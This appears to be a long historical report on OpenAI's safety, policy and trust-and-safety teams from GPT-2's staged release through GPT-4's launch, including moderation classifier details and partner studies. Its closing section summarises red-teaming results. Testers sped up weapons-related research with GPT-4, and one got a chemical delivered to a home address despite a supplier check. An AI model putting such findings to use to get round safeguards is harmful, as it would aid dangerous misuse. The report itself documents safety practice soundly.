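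OpenAI knew that other groups could build the same thing. It wanted to limit how many could do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss what they should publish. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version (parameters) | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Promised to discuss its strategy again in six months |
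| May | 355 million | Began sharing the two larger versions with partners, and published sample outputs for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | Published a technical report and a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published a detector and a model card |

OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. It did not mention stages or any plan to release the full model in the February announcement. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also dates the staged plan to the May update.

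In May OpenAI explained how it had weighed the second step, releasing the 355-million-parameter version. It considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how much human help this took, how soon others would publish something similar, what uses and misuses it had seen, and how much demand there was for good uses. It thought many groups could already train something like the 355-million-parameter version, which it judged riskier than the smallest version but much less risky than the full model.

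A staged release achieves little if somebody else publishes the full model first. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. An independent researcher, Conor Leahy, announced that he too had replicated the model and meant to publish it in defiance of OpenAI. Yet when OpenAI took its third step, nobody had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Some groups had chosen to wait, including the software company Hugging Face, which held back its large version of a GPT-2 chatbot, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which held back their news-writing model, Grover. In 2022, by contrast, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through its own servers, but the weights (the model's trained parameters) leaked 12 days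 later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

The policy team did not make these decisions alone. The February post's seven authors included Clark and Brundage from the policy side, but also Dario Amodei, who ran research, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Nolan describes Brundage as closely involved in the discussions about the release, which fits the role of an influential adviser. Nothing suggests that he or Clark could have blocked the release.

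### What the partners and the monitoring found

OpenAI gave four outside institutions access to the unreleased GPT-2 model. Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written disinformation. The Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism and extremism looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognize the model's text after someone retrained the model on a specialized subject. OpenAI described the partnerships and the staged release plan at length in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

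In one group of readers at Cornell, 72% found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Someone had selected the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In August, OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version and wrote in the same post that results like these made it generally more cautious about releasing language models.

By November, Cornell had credibility scores for each size. On a 10-point scale, readers gave the full model's text 6.91, the 774-million version's 6.72 and the 355-million version's 6.07. OpenAI concluded that the full model added little over the 774-million version, which made it more willing to release it. That comparison was sensible but limited, because a company that compares each model only with the previous one can accept a large total increase in small increments. The gain over the 355-million version, which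 was public in May, was 0.84, more than four times the 0.19 that OpenAI cited.

The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist) and got usable propaganda from each. This showed that misuse was possible, but not that any extremist wanted to try it.

Detection went badly. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but machines write so little of the text on a website that most of the posts it flagged could still be human. Suppose a site receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, and the detector is also right about 95% of the human posts. It would flag 9,500 machine posts and 49,500 human ones, so 84% of the flagged posts would be human. OpenAI thought a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. At 99.9%, the detector would flag 9,990 machine posts and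 990 human ones, so only 9% of the flagged posts would be human.

OpenAI also looked for real-world misuse of GPT-2. It found some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It acknowledged that it could not see every threat. The result is also hard to interpret because few people had had access to the strongest version. The smaller versions are better evidence, because the public had had the smallest for nine months and the 355-million-parameter version for six. If criminals had badly wanted a model to write spam, some would probably have tried those.

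By November the delay no longer offered much protection, because other groups had released larger models since August. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

### The charge of hype, in 2019 and again in 2025

Many AI researchers thought in 2019 that OpenAI had exaggerated the model's danger, and some called the episode a publicity stunt. OpenAI had invited that charge by demonstrating the model to selected news outlets while other researchers could not examine it. EFF, a digital rights organization, left open whether OpenAI should have withheld the model but objected to hints of danger without evidence. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had copied the staged release for Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned the fanfare.

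OpenAI also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* rejected the comparison with Photoshop, an older tool for making fakes, which society had survived. It argued that fakes had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

The charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity fits its demonstrations to journalists better than its conduct over the following nine months. If it had only wanted headlines, it would not have needed to negotiate legal agreements with four universities and institutes, or to publish results that made its own detector look inadequate. But OpenAI could have been sincerely concerned and also wanted publicity, and its February post ended with an invitation to apply for jobs.

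OpenAI returned to the argument in March 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which contrasted two views of how AGI might develop. If AGI arrives in one sudden leap, today's weak systems are useful mainly as practice, and it makes sense to treat them with far more caution than their abilities deserve. If progress is gradual, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from people's use of the current one, so releasing models helps safety. OpenAI said that it used to hold the first view, giving its handling of GPT-2 as an example, and now held the second.

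Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, accused it of rewriting history. He wrote on X that none of the caution over GPT-2 had depended on expecting a sudden leap. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which he called "100% consistent" with its current policy of gradual deployment. Many security experts had thanked it at the time. The new account seemed to him to treat worries as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and he thought this was a very dangerous attitude towards advanced AI.

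The documents of 2019 mostly support him. The February post gives misuse as the reason for holding the model back and doesn't mention a sudden leap. Clark did connect GPT-2 with AGI that August, when he told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. So OpenAI was right in 2025 that GPT-2 had partly been practice. But practice is just as useful if progress is gradual, and may be more useful, since lessons from a weak system then carry over better to a strong one.

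Brundage's "100%" is too strong, though. OpenAI announced the steps only in May, and it learned a good deal from studies by chosen partners before the public had the full model. Neither side dwelt on the practical difference between publishing a model's weights and offering the model through an API. Anyone could keep a copy of GPT-2's weights once OpenAI had published them, but OpenAI can cut off an API customer who misuses a model. Extra caution therefore made more sense for GPT-2 than it would have for the same model behind an API.

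Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance program at Oxford, told Nolan that learning from deployment works best when releases are frequent and differ only slightly. GPT-2's staged release came closer to this than the later jump to GPT-3. Each version of GPT-2 had two to three times as many parameters as the last, while GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many as the full GPT-2.

### What became routine, and who decided

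Several of OpenAI's now routine practices began with this group. The GPT-3 paper of 2020 included a section on misuse, which continued the kind of monitoring that OpenAI had done for GPT-2. Such a section could warn readers and colleagues but could not delay a release, and OpenAI opened its API to outside developers within weeks of the paper's publication.

The system card also has a precursor in the GPT-2 release. In November 2019 OpenAI published a model card for GPT-2, a short document on the model's properties and known problems, in a format that Mitchell and other researchers had proposed. The company had tested GPT-2 for gender, racial and religious bias and used the results in the card. A system card covers more because many of a commercial product's safeguards, such as filters and limits on who gets access, are outside the model. OpenAI published an early one in 2022 for DALL-E 2,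 its image generator. In a farewell post, Brundage credits his teams with driving the first several system cards. He was describing his own record, but the claim fits the group's work since 2019. By 2025 OpenAI was citing its system cards as one of the places where it set out its deployment criteria.

Writing the card gave the group some leverage, because an executive who knows a risk will be made public has a reason to reduce it first. The group still couldn't make anyone reduce the risk or delay the launch.

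Brundage also says that his teams started OpenAI's external red teaming program, which later recruited outside experts to test GPT-4. The Middlebury project had worked in much the same way, with OpenAI giving specialists in extremism a model and letting them try to do harm with it. Here too the group could organize the tests and report the findings, but others, including the Deployment Safety Board from 2021, decided how to respond.

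Research on influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion) grew out of the same partnerships. Cornell and Middlebury, two of the four GPT-2 partners, worked on disinformation and propaganda, and in January 2023 OpenAI published a long report on influence operations with researchers at Georgetown and Stanford. The report's advice was meant for governments and social media companies as much as for OpenAI, and none of them had to follow it. This work may also have taken up too much of the group's attention, since the misuse OpenAI later encountered included spam. Spam was already on the February 2019 list, and was one of the few uses that the monitoring found people discussing.

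The group's role was advisory, so its influence depended on whether the people in charge listened. Brundage described his teams' work as "shaping OpenAI's deployment practices" and his last job as advising the executives and the board. Even the group's papers had to pass the company's publication review. Brundage had helped write several versions of the review rules and thought some limits were reasonable, but by the time he left in 2024 he found the rules too restrictive.

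### Rosie Campbell and the team she joined in 2021

Rosie Campbell told the court in May 2026 that OpenAI had two long-term safety teams when she started, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report on the trial. One worked on aligning AI with human values, and the other, which she was on, worked on preparing the world for superhuman AI. She also described the company's turn from research to products.

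In 2021 this second team, which worked to prepare the world for advanced AI, was Policy Research. Some press reports call it "AGI readiness", but that name came later. Brundage ran Policy Research before he ran AGI Readiness, and The Mendocino Voice puts Campbell on a "Readiness Team" in 2024.

Campbell didn't start in Policy Research either. She joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies and processes for the API, which was product-side work, and moved later. A 2022 biography from the Foresight Institute still describes her as a technical program manager leading "a team of safety specialists" on the responsible use of language models. The phrase is a description, not a team name, but it matches what OpenAI called Applied Safety. On the policy side, she later led a team called Policy Frontiers, according to Roots of Progress' *Rosie Campbell*. The team studied subjects such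 as the governance of AI agents and the ethics of digital minds.

She joined OpenAI from the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed nonprofit, where she had worked on responsible publication practices. OpenAI had started a joint project with the Partnership on that subject in June 2019, extending the GPT-2 experiment beyond the company.

Her testimony is good evidence of how the change felt to someone who cared about long-term risk. Her description of OpenAI in 2021 as "research-focused" needs some care, because the company had already been selling access to its models for a year when it hired her to help make that business safe. The phrase can only mean that OpenAI was more focused on research then than it was later. In OpenAI's favor, she also told the jury that Musk's own company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety. In November 2023 she had signed the staff letter asking for Altman's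 return, because she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft.

### How much of it passed to Preparedness

Policy Research can look like an early version of Preparedness because both asked what people could do with a model that they could not do before. The table compares the group's earlier work with the framework that OpenAI (2023) published in December.

| Work of the policy group | Where it stood in December 2023 |
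|---|---|
| Measuring how convincing a model's text is | Passed to Preparedness, as a risk category called persuasion |
| Asking what a model adds to existing tools | Passed to Preparedness, with four levels of risk |
| Watching for misuse and forecasting it | Passed in part; Preparedness tracked and forecast catastrophic risks |
| Outside testers | Shared; Preparedness was to arrange outside audits with a separate Trustworthy AI team |
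| Advice on frontier models | Stayed with Policy Research, as one of several teams consulted |
| Bias and other social effects | Outside the framework |
| Regulation, computing power and the economy | Stayed with the policy researchers |

The continuity is clearest in persuasion. The 2023 framework rates a model as low risk if its writing is about as persuasive as a poor article, and medium risk if it is as persuasive as ordinary human writing, such as an opinion piece in a respected newspaper. Researchers at Cornell had already used human writing as a standard in 2019, when they compared how believable readers found GPT-2's text and New York Times articles. Their scores can't be converted into the framework's risk levels, because a reader can believe an article without changing their mind.

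The framework also covered a model's ability to break into computer systems, and to copy itself or carry out AI research without help. These parts have less to do with the GPT-2 work. Campbell worked on evaluations of dangerous capabilities while she was in Policy Research, so the group was familiar with this area too, but it is unclear how much of that work came before 2023.

The larger change was that a finding could now block a deployment, because the framework let OpenAI deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower. The policy group had never had a rule like that. When Cornell reported its credibility scores, OpenAI had not defined which score was too high, so people debated it each time. Under the framework, someone still had to judge the risk level, and OpenAI called its own thresholds speculative.

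Policy Research handed over methods to Preparedness but did not become that team, and the framework still lists the two separately. Policy Research became AGI Readiness under Brundage, and OpenAI disbanded it when he left in 2024. The economists went to the company's new chief economist, some projects went to a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam, and the remaining staff moved to other teams or left.

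## Trust and safety and the screening of products, 2020 to mid-2023

Selling GPT-3 through an API, instead of publishing its weights, let OpenAI choose its customers. In 2020 its staff reviewed applications one at a time. By the end of 2022 developers could launch without asking for approval, and OpenAI relied on software and investigators to find misuse afterwards.

### Getting an application approved

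The API opened in June 2020 as a free, two-month private beta, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). By September, tens of thousands of people had applied to the academic program alone, and OpenAI was at first admitting very few of them. Developers with access could experiment, but they needed separate approval to offer an application to the public.

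OpenAI's guidelines showed developers which uses it was likely to approve. According to *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021), reviewers decided case by case, and OpenAI's definition of safety covered physical, psychological and social harm, which left the reviewers plenty of discretion. One program in the book answers questions only from a file of prepared answers, and Tingiris judged it "Almost-always approvable" under the guidelines.

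OpenAI refused applications that led people to think a human was writing, according to a reply in the developer forum thread *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?* It also refused tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts. It refused open-ended chatbots because users might become attached to them, misuse them or ask them for medical or legal advice, according to the thread *Is it allowed if I use the API*.

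Suppose that in the autumn of 2021 two developers have built a chemistry tutor for schools on GPT-3. To launch it they fill in OpenAI's Pre-Launch Review Request, which takes them through these steps:

1. They describe the tutor in at most five lines, say who they are and estimate how much they will spend. For $100 they get just under 1.7 million tokens (fragments of words) from davinci, the largest GPT-3 model. At 500 tokens per exchange, that pays for about 3,300 questions.
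2. They record a video of up to two minutes for each feature. It has to include at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input, so they show a pupil asking how to make a poisonous gas and the tutor declining.
3. They state how much text a pupil can enter, how long an answer can be and who the users are. They also list their safeguards, such as filters, limits on use, human checks and a notice that a machine wrote the answers.
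4. They typically hear back within two business days. OpenAI approves the tutor, asks for more information or turns it down.

A tutor that sticks to chemistry would probably pass. If the developers later wanted it to chat with lonely pupils about anything, they would have to submit the new feature, which would probably fail under the chatbot rule.

The procedure made developers think about misuse before they had any users, but reviewers mostly saw what developers chose to show them, and they couldn't tell from a short video what thousands of pupils would type.

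### Disputes over chatbots

Some developers found the chatbot rules arbitrary. In the forum thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, one complained that a rule change had made their application impermissible halfway through development. A reply quoted the warnings in OpenAI's documentation about false medical information, discriminatory attitudes, personal distress and incitement to violence. The developer answered that a character in a game would not mislead anyone about a medical emergency, and suspected that the ban on "non-platonic" replies was meant to protect OpenAI's image. Another developer was more sympathetic to the rules because their own test chatbot, running without a content filter, had repeatedly told them that using a racist word was not racist.

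The developer was right to complain about changing rules but underestimated the risks of games. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in the spring of 2021, recalls in DT Next's *Moral hazard* that a prominent customer's text-based role-playing game kept turning into sexual fantasies, including some about children and violent abductions. Players started some of these, and the model started others. That November, OpenAI (2021) banned adult content across the API, explaining that its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. The game may have been one reason for the ban, which also stopped adults from writing harmless erotica.

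That year OpenAI also told Jason Rohrer to either dilute his service, Project December, to prevent possible misuse or shut it down, according to Futurism. People could create their own chatbots on the service, and one man had made his resemble his dead fiancée. Rohrer called OpenAI's staff unimaginative and uncurious. His users could clearly become attached to a chatbot, as OpenAI feared, but it was less clear whether that harmed them, and OpenAI was acting on possible misuse.

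### The first content filter

OpenAI also gave developers a filter to run on GPT-3's output. According to the forum guide *Getting Started with the OpenAI API and Node.js/JavaScript*, it labeled text 0 if it was safe, 1 if it was sensitive, such as text about politics or religion, and 2 if it was unsafe, such as hateful, profane or sexually explicit text.

The filter returned each label with the natural logarithm of its probability. OpenAI's sample code kept a label of 2 (unsafe) only if that number was above −0.355, a probability of about 70% ($e^{-0.355} \approx 0.70$). Otherwise it used whichever of 0 (safe) and 1 (sensitive) was more probable. An application using this code would therefore treat an answer as sensitive or safe even if the filter gave it a 60% probability of being unsafe.

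A developer tested the content filter on a list of animal names, according to *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names output*. The filter returned a 2 with a log probability of −0.3544 (a probability of 70.16%), just above the cut-off of 70.12%, and so labeled the list unsafe. The first person to reply had the rule backwards and said the text was fine. In another thread, *How does the content filter work?*, a reply apparently from OpenAI's staff said the filter was meant to err on the side of caution.

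The filter used a single label for every kind of objectionable text, so developers could not tell whether a text was sexual, hateful or merely rude. This made it a poor fit for customers with different needs, such as a school and a crime novelist.

### From approval to monitoring

OpenAI loosened its controls in stages. Most of the dates below come from the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026).

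| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 18 November 2021 | OpenAI ended the waiting list but kept the review |
| 9 March 2022 | It reorganized its guidelines around a procedure called App Review |
| 25 October 2022 | Developers still submitted applications but no longer had to wait for approval |
| 9 November 2022 | They no longer had to register applications at all |
| 15 February 2023 | OpenAI merged its rules on uses and on content into one set |

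OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* best explains the thinking behind this. Eight staff members signed it in March 2022, including Brundage from policy research, Leike from alignment and Adler. By then, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. Its rules, detection tools and early risk assessments had focused on the wrong threats.

OpenAI had limited the length of outputs because earlier influence operations had paid people to write long misleading articles. The limits inconvenienced honest customers but did little to reduce how often people broke the rules, which OpenAI discovered only by letting a few customers generate longer texts and watching what they did. It came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater danger.

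OpenAI said it ended the waiting list because it had grown more confident in detecting misuse. It also admitted that it had reacted more slowly where it had no clear policy. In March 2022 it still counted the review of applications among its safeguards. In March 2023 a spokesperson explained the decision to drop this review, telling TechCrunch that "the overwhelming majority of apps" had passed and that monitoring had improved significantly over the past year (*OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train its models*). OpenAI now monitored the applications' traffic and investigated suspicious applications.

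Three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it stopped requiring developers to register, so ending the review was not a response to ChatGPT's success. Altman announced the change in a tweet on 1 March 2023, which Gizmodo (2023) quotes, and TechCrunch reported it as a new policy. But OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* lists it among changes made over the previous six months, which fits the changelog.

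Monitoring let investigators see what an application's users actually did, and an honest developer with a harmless product no longer had to wait. OpenAI could also take on far more customers without hiring reviewers to match. TechCrunch noted that the company was under growing pressure to make a profit after Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment, and commercial reasons probably mattered as well as safety ones.

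The main loss was that OpenAI now usually acted only after something had gone wrong. It also no longer had a file on each application's purpose, users and safeguards. The high approval rate is weaker evidence against the review than the spokesperson implied. Some developers will have read the guidelines and either dropped a bad idea, which would not appear in the figures, or added a filter before applying, which would appear only as an approval. OpenAI published no figures on rejected or revised applications, so nobody outside the company can say how much the review prevented.

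### The moderation classifier of August 2022

Monitoring on this scale needed better software than the old filter. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described its successor, a small GPT model that gives each text eight scores. Five are for the broad categories of sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three are for the worst forms of the first three categories: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence.

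The hardest part was finding examples to learn from. Only 0.04% of the customer prompts that the researchers sampled involved self-harm, and only 0.017% contained hateful threats. At those rates, a labeler would read about 2,500 prompts to find one about self-harm. The researchers therefore used the classifier itself to choose what people should label:

1. They took a large random sample of customer traffic, masked personal details and had the current classifier score it.
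2. They picked some texts at random, some with high scores in a category and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.
3. People labeled these texts, the researchers retrained the classifier on them, and the cycle started again.

In a trial, each round added about 2,000 texts. This method found about 13 hateful threats per round, while random selection would have found fewer than one on average.

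OpenAI could hardly have built a tool that worked on customer traffic without training it on some of that traffic. A version trained only on public data scored 0.06 at spotting self-harm in customer traffic, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised the score to 0.09, and adding 60,000 labeled customer texts raised it to 0.62.

The scale is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that belong to a category, and recall is the share of the category's texts that the classifier flags. A lower cut-off usually raises recall and reduces precision, and the area summarizes this trade-off across all cut-offs. Simple accuracy would be useless here, because a classifier that flagged nothing would still be correct on self-harm for about 99.96% of all prompts.

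The table gives the results on public texts that OpenAI had labeled with its own categories. Perspective, made by Google's Jigsaw unit, is an older tool for detecting toxic comments.

| Category | OpenAI's classifier | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.97 | 0.87 (approximate match) |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.76 | – |
| Hate | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Hateful threats | 0.73 | – |
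| Violence | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.61 | – |
| Self-harm | 0.81 | – |
| Harassment | 0.62 | 0.39 (approximate match) |

OpenAI had an advantage on this test because its classifier had learned the same categories. Perspective did better in four of five categories on Jigsaw's own collection of comments. OpenAI's classifier was better at finding hate speech in two outside collections, one of tweets and one from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, neither of which was in its training data.

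The paper does not give the score cut-offs that OpenAI used to investigate or ban customers, so these figures do not show when the company acted. The right cut-off also depends on the application. The classifier is meant to count "I will kill you" as violence, which suits an application for schools but not one for writing thrillers.

An early version of the moderation model was highly confident that the words "black women" were hateful. The researchers trained it on pairs of sentences that applied the same insult to a group of people and to an object, such as a black blanket, so that it had to consider the insult and its target together. This helped, but the word "gay" could still raise the score for hate, and "her" could raise the score for sexual content. Only about 5% of the training texts were not in English, and the researchers had not rigorously tested the model in other languages.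 OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* later reported better results in other languages from a replacement based on GPT-4o.

OpenAI opened the classifier to API customers on 10 August 2022 and let them use it free to check text from OpenAI's models. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) named Inworld, a company that makes virtual characters, as an early user. The classifier had no harassment category at first because the researchers were still improving it.

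The classifier left large gaps. It did not check for political campaigning, spam, deception or malware, which OpenAI's content rules of November 2021 also banned. A single advertisement for a dubious medicine can look harmless and become spam only when it is repeated a thousand times. Instructions for making a poisonous gas would probably have passed too, since they neither depict nor praise violence. People still had to find such cases by other means.

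### Adler, Willner and their teams

Adler joined OpenAI shortly after the API launched, according to Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, and stayed for four years. He reviewed customers, and Fortune (2025), drawing on his LinkedIn profile, reports that he also led safety research and programs for product launches and for speculative long-term AI systems. He co-wrote the classifier paper with Lilian Weng, Sandhini Agarwal and five others.

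Rosie Campbell's team, which was probably part of Applied Safety, almost certainly reviewed the applications. The review form gave developers an address for "safety specialists" where they could send questions, and Campbell's 2022 biography uses the same term for the team she led. No source explains how her role related to Adler's.

Dave Willner became OpenAI's first head of trust and safety in February 2022. He had started at Facebook in 2008, helping users reset their passwords, then joined its original team of moderators and wrote its first systematic content policies, according to Stanford's *Dave Willner*. He later built the team that wrote Airbnb's rules for users. After leaving Airbnb in 2021, he advised OpenAI as a consultant before taking the job.

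OpenAI had been policing customers for well over a year when it appointed Willner to lead the work. He had already written rules for a very large number of people and built teams to apply them. The boundary between his team and Applied Safety is unclear, since reviewing an application and enforcing rules on it are closely related jobs.

OpenAI seems to have published neither team's size, and the reporting lines are also uncertain. Murati had run both research and product since December 2020, so both teams probably reported to her, directly or indirectly. She also took over trust and safety when Willner left, but that arrangement was temporary, so it is weak evidence of the earlier reporting lines.

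### What ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT was the kind of open-ended chatbot that OpenAI had refused to let its customers build. OpenAI had more control over ChatGPT than over a customer's product, and it had trained the model on human feedback, but people could still grow attached to the chatbot or ask it for medical advice. API customers had been responsible for policing their own users and could lose access if they failed. People used ChatGPT directly through OpenAI, so OpenAI had to police them itself.

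ChatGPT also brought in far more people. In November 2021 OpenAI had tens of thousands of developers on its API. OpenAI (2024) reported more than a hundred million users and millions of developers by May 2024. These figures come from well before and well after ChatGPT's first months, so they don't measure how fast the workload grew in early 2023. In *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, from May 2023, Altman said ChatGPT was free in most of the world. A user could therefore break the rules without having a business or even a credit card.

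The public also wanted to know how the model should behave. InstructGPT's researchers had put off the hard decisions about what the model should refuse, and OpenAI now had to make them for everyone. *‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023) describes the guidelines OpenAI published in February 2023. ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests for pornography and, on subjects like racism, to describe different people's views without judging one group good or bad. Developers had shared responsibility for such choices in their own products, but OpenAI alone was responsible for ChatGPT's answers.

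Evidence about new kinds of abuse in these months is much thinner. OpenAI had said in March 2022 that it was looking for ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year, but it seems to have published none that compare misuse before and after ChatGPT. By July the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating how the company collected data and whether its products harmed people by spreading false information, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Head of Trust and Safety Steps Down for Advisory Role*. Members of the public might believe false information that could lead a business customer to complain or leave.

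The API was also reaching many more consumers. OpenAI offered the model behind ChatGPT to developers on 1 March 2023. Snapchat, which had 750 million monthly users, launched one of the first products to use it, a chatbot called My AI in its Snapchat+ service. OpenAI no longer required a review before such products went live.

On the same day, OpenAI stopped using API customers' data to improve its services unless they agreed. Many customers had wanted this change, which improved their privacy. It may also have made the classifier harder to keep up to date, because labeled customer traffic had been its most useful training data.

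### Willner's departure and the search for an engineer

Willner announced in July 2023 that he was stepping down. He wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI and his children were both going through "a high-intensity phase" and that he had realized he would have to put one first. His main goal for the summer was to teach his children to swim and ride bikes. He called the choice easy and said he hoped that explaining it publicly would make such decisions seem more normal.

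The Decoder's *As AI safety concerns mount, OpenAI’s trust and safety head steps down* reported the news alongside Brockman's meeting with the White House about AI safety, and TheWrap reported it alongside the federal investigation. Neither outlet offered evidence that these influenced his decision. His account is plausible. OpenAI had been a company selling to developers, and ChatGPT changed his job into one he found hard to combine with raising young children.

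Murati took over the team temporarily, and Willner agreed to advise until the end of the year (Jeans, 2023, *OpenAI’s Head of Trust and Safety, Dave Willner, steps down*). OpenAI said it wanted "a technically-skilled lead" to design, develop and implement systems for the safe use and "scalable growth" of its technology.

This described someone unlike Willner, who had spent his career writing rules and building the teams that applied them. The description fits what OpenAI had been doing since 2022, when it stopped approving applications by hand and built a classifier to monitor traffic. OpenAI later used GPT-4 to help write content policies and make moderation decisions, which let it revise its rules faster and spared human moderators some abusive material.

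One sentence from a press statement is limited evidence, though. NDTV's *Amid Job Pressure, OpenAI's Head Of Trust And Safety Steps Down* (2023) reported that OpenAI had already described the team's job as building "the processes and capabilities to prevent misuse and abuse of AI technologies", so systems had been part of the work under Willner too. Engineering also could not replace his kind of expertise. Markov and colleagues had found that vague instructions made labelers rely on their own judgment, and that the resulting inconsistent labels impaired the classifier. People still had to decide where a hateful remark becomes a threat before software could detect one.

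OpenAI probably wanted a leader who would treat those decisions as one part of a technical system. The Information reported that the company abandoned its search for one and divided the work among three new teams.

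## The GPT-4 launch as a test of the old arrangement

Every group described so far worked on GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card and several pages of credits that list employees by task, so it is the clearest record of who did which part of the safety work. It contains much less about who approved the launch, and the evidence on that comes from two corporate policy documents, press reports and people who had left the company.

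### Seven months from training to release

OpenAI's safety work on GPT-4 began with the training data. Staff used classifiers and a word list to find and remove documents that probably contained inappropriate erotic text. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, training ended and OpenAI began recruiting outside testers. By its own account, OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before launching GPT-4. The table shows who led the main steps.

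| Step | Leads named in the credits | Probable home |
|---|---|---|
| Outside red teaming | Lama Ahmad | Policy research |
| System card | Sandhini Agarwal, Gretchen Krueger | Policy research |
| Alignment training | Jan Leike, Ryan Lowe | Alignment research |
| Refusals and model safety | Johannes Heidecke, Chong Zhang | Alignment research or applied safety |
| Policy on refusals and detection | Andrea Vallone | Trust and safety |
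| Usage policy | Kim Malfacini | Trust and safety |
| Monitoring and response | Derek Chen | Trust and safety |

The last column is partly a guess. The policy research entries rest on Brundage's claim that his teams started the red teaming program and drove the first system cards. The trust and safety entries are more certain, because the credits also list those three people under trust and safety headings. Refusal training is the hardest to place. The credits put it under reinforcement learning and alignment, but Zhang had also co-written the paper on the product-side moderation classifier.

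Training GPT-4 to refuse a single kind of request could therefore involve most of the company's safety staff. If an outside chemist got the model to explain how to make a poisonous gas, Ahmad's program would identify the failure, Vallone's policy would state what the model should have done, Heidecke and Zhang would train the model to refuse, and Chen's monitors would look for users who got the answer anyway.

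The credits name an overall lead for pretraining and another for reinforcement learning and alignment, but none for safety. Agarwal came closest, as co-lead of the system card and "launch safety lead". Lilian Weng, whom OpenAI asked after the launch to centralize its safety work, is listed as applied research lead. The groups did cooperate on the system card and its analysis of broader effects, for which the credits list 42 people, including Willner from trust and safety, Brundage from policy research and Lowe from alignment.

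OpenAI's usage rules barred customers from using GPT-4 for high-risk government decisions, such as those in policing or asylum cases, and for offering legal or health advice. The company monitored traffic with reviewers and software, and could warn, suspend or, in severe cases, ban users who repeatedly asked for prohibited content. GPT-4 also helped staff build classifiers for new kinds of content faster than before. They gave the model a draft content policy and had it label test texts. When it got one wrong, they looked for the gap in the policy that had led to the mistake.

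### What the outside experts found

More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4. Their main fields were fairness, alignment research, trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. In each round, OpenAI guessed which areas carried the most risk, the experts tried to get the model to behave harmfully in those areas, and OpenAI added safeguards and had them test again. OpenAI later thanked 41 people by name and noted that their participation did not mean they endorsed its deployment plans.

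The weapons experts put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. Research with GPT-4 was faster, in some cases by several hours, and no less accurate. OpenAI concluded that the model wasn't enough to build a weapon, which also takes materials and equipment, but that it could help people without scientific training find and understand scattered public information. Its answers were often vague or wrong, especially the long ones, and the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. They did not estimate how likely anyone was to use GPT-4 to help build a weapon.

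Another tester connected GPT-4 to software for searching the chemical literature, looking up molecules and checking whether a supplier sold them. The system started from a harmless leukemia drug and found similar compounds for sale. The tester then tried to order one of the proposed chemicals. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had recognized a genuine researcher or made a mistake.

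The cybersecurity experts were less impressed. GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. It wrote realistic phishing emails if someone first gave it background on the target.

OpenAI had chosen people for their research or industry experience, and most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. The company acknowledged that this selection probably favored risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. Staff also designed and tested the safeguards mostly in English.

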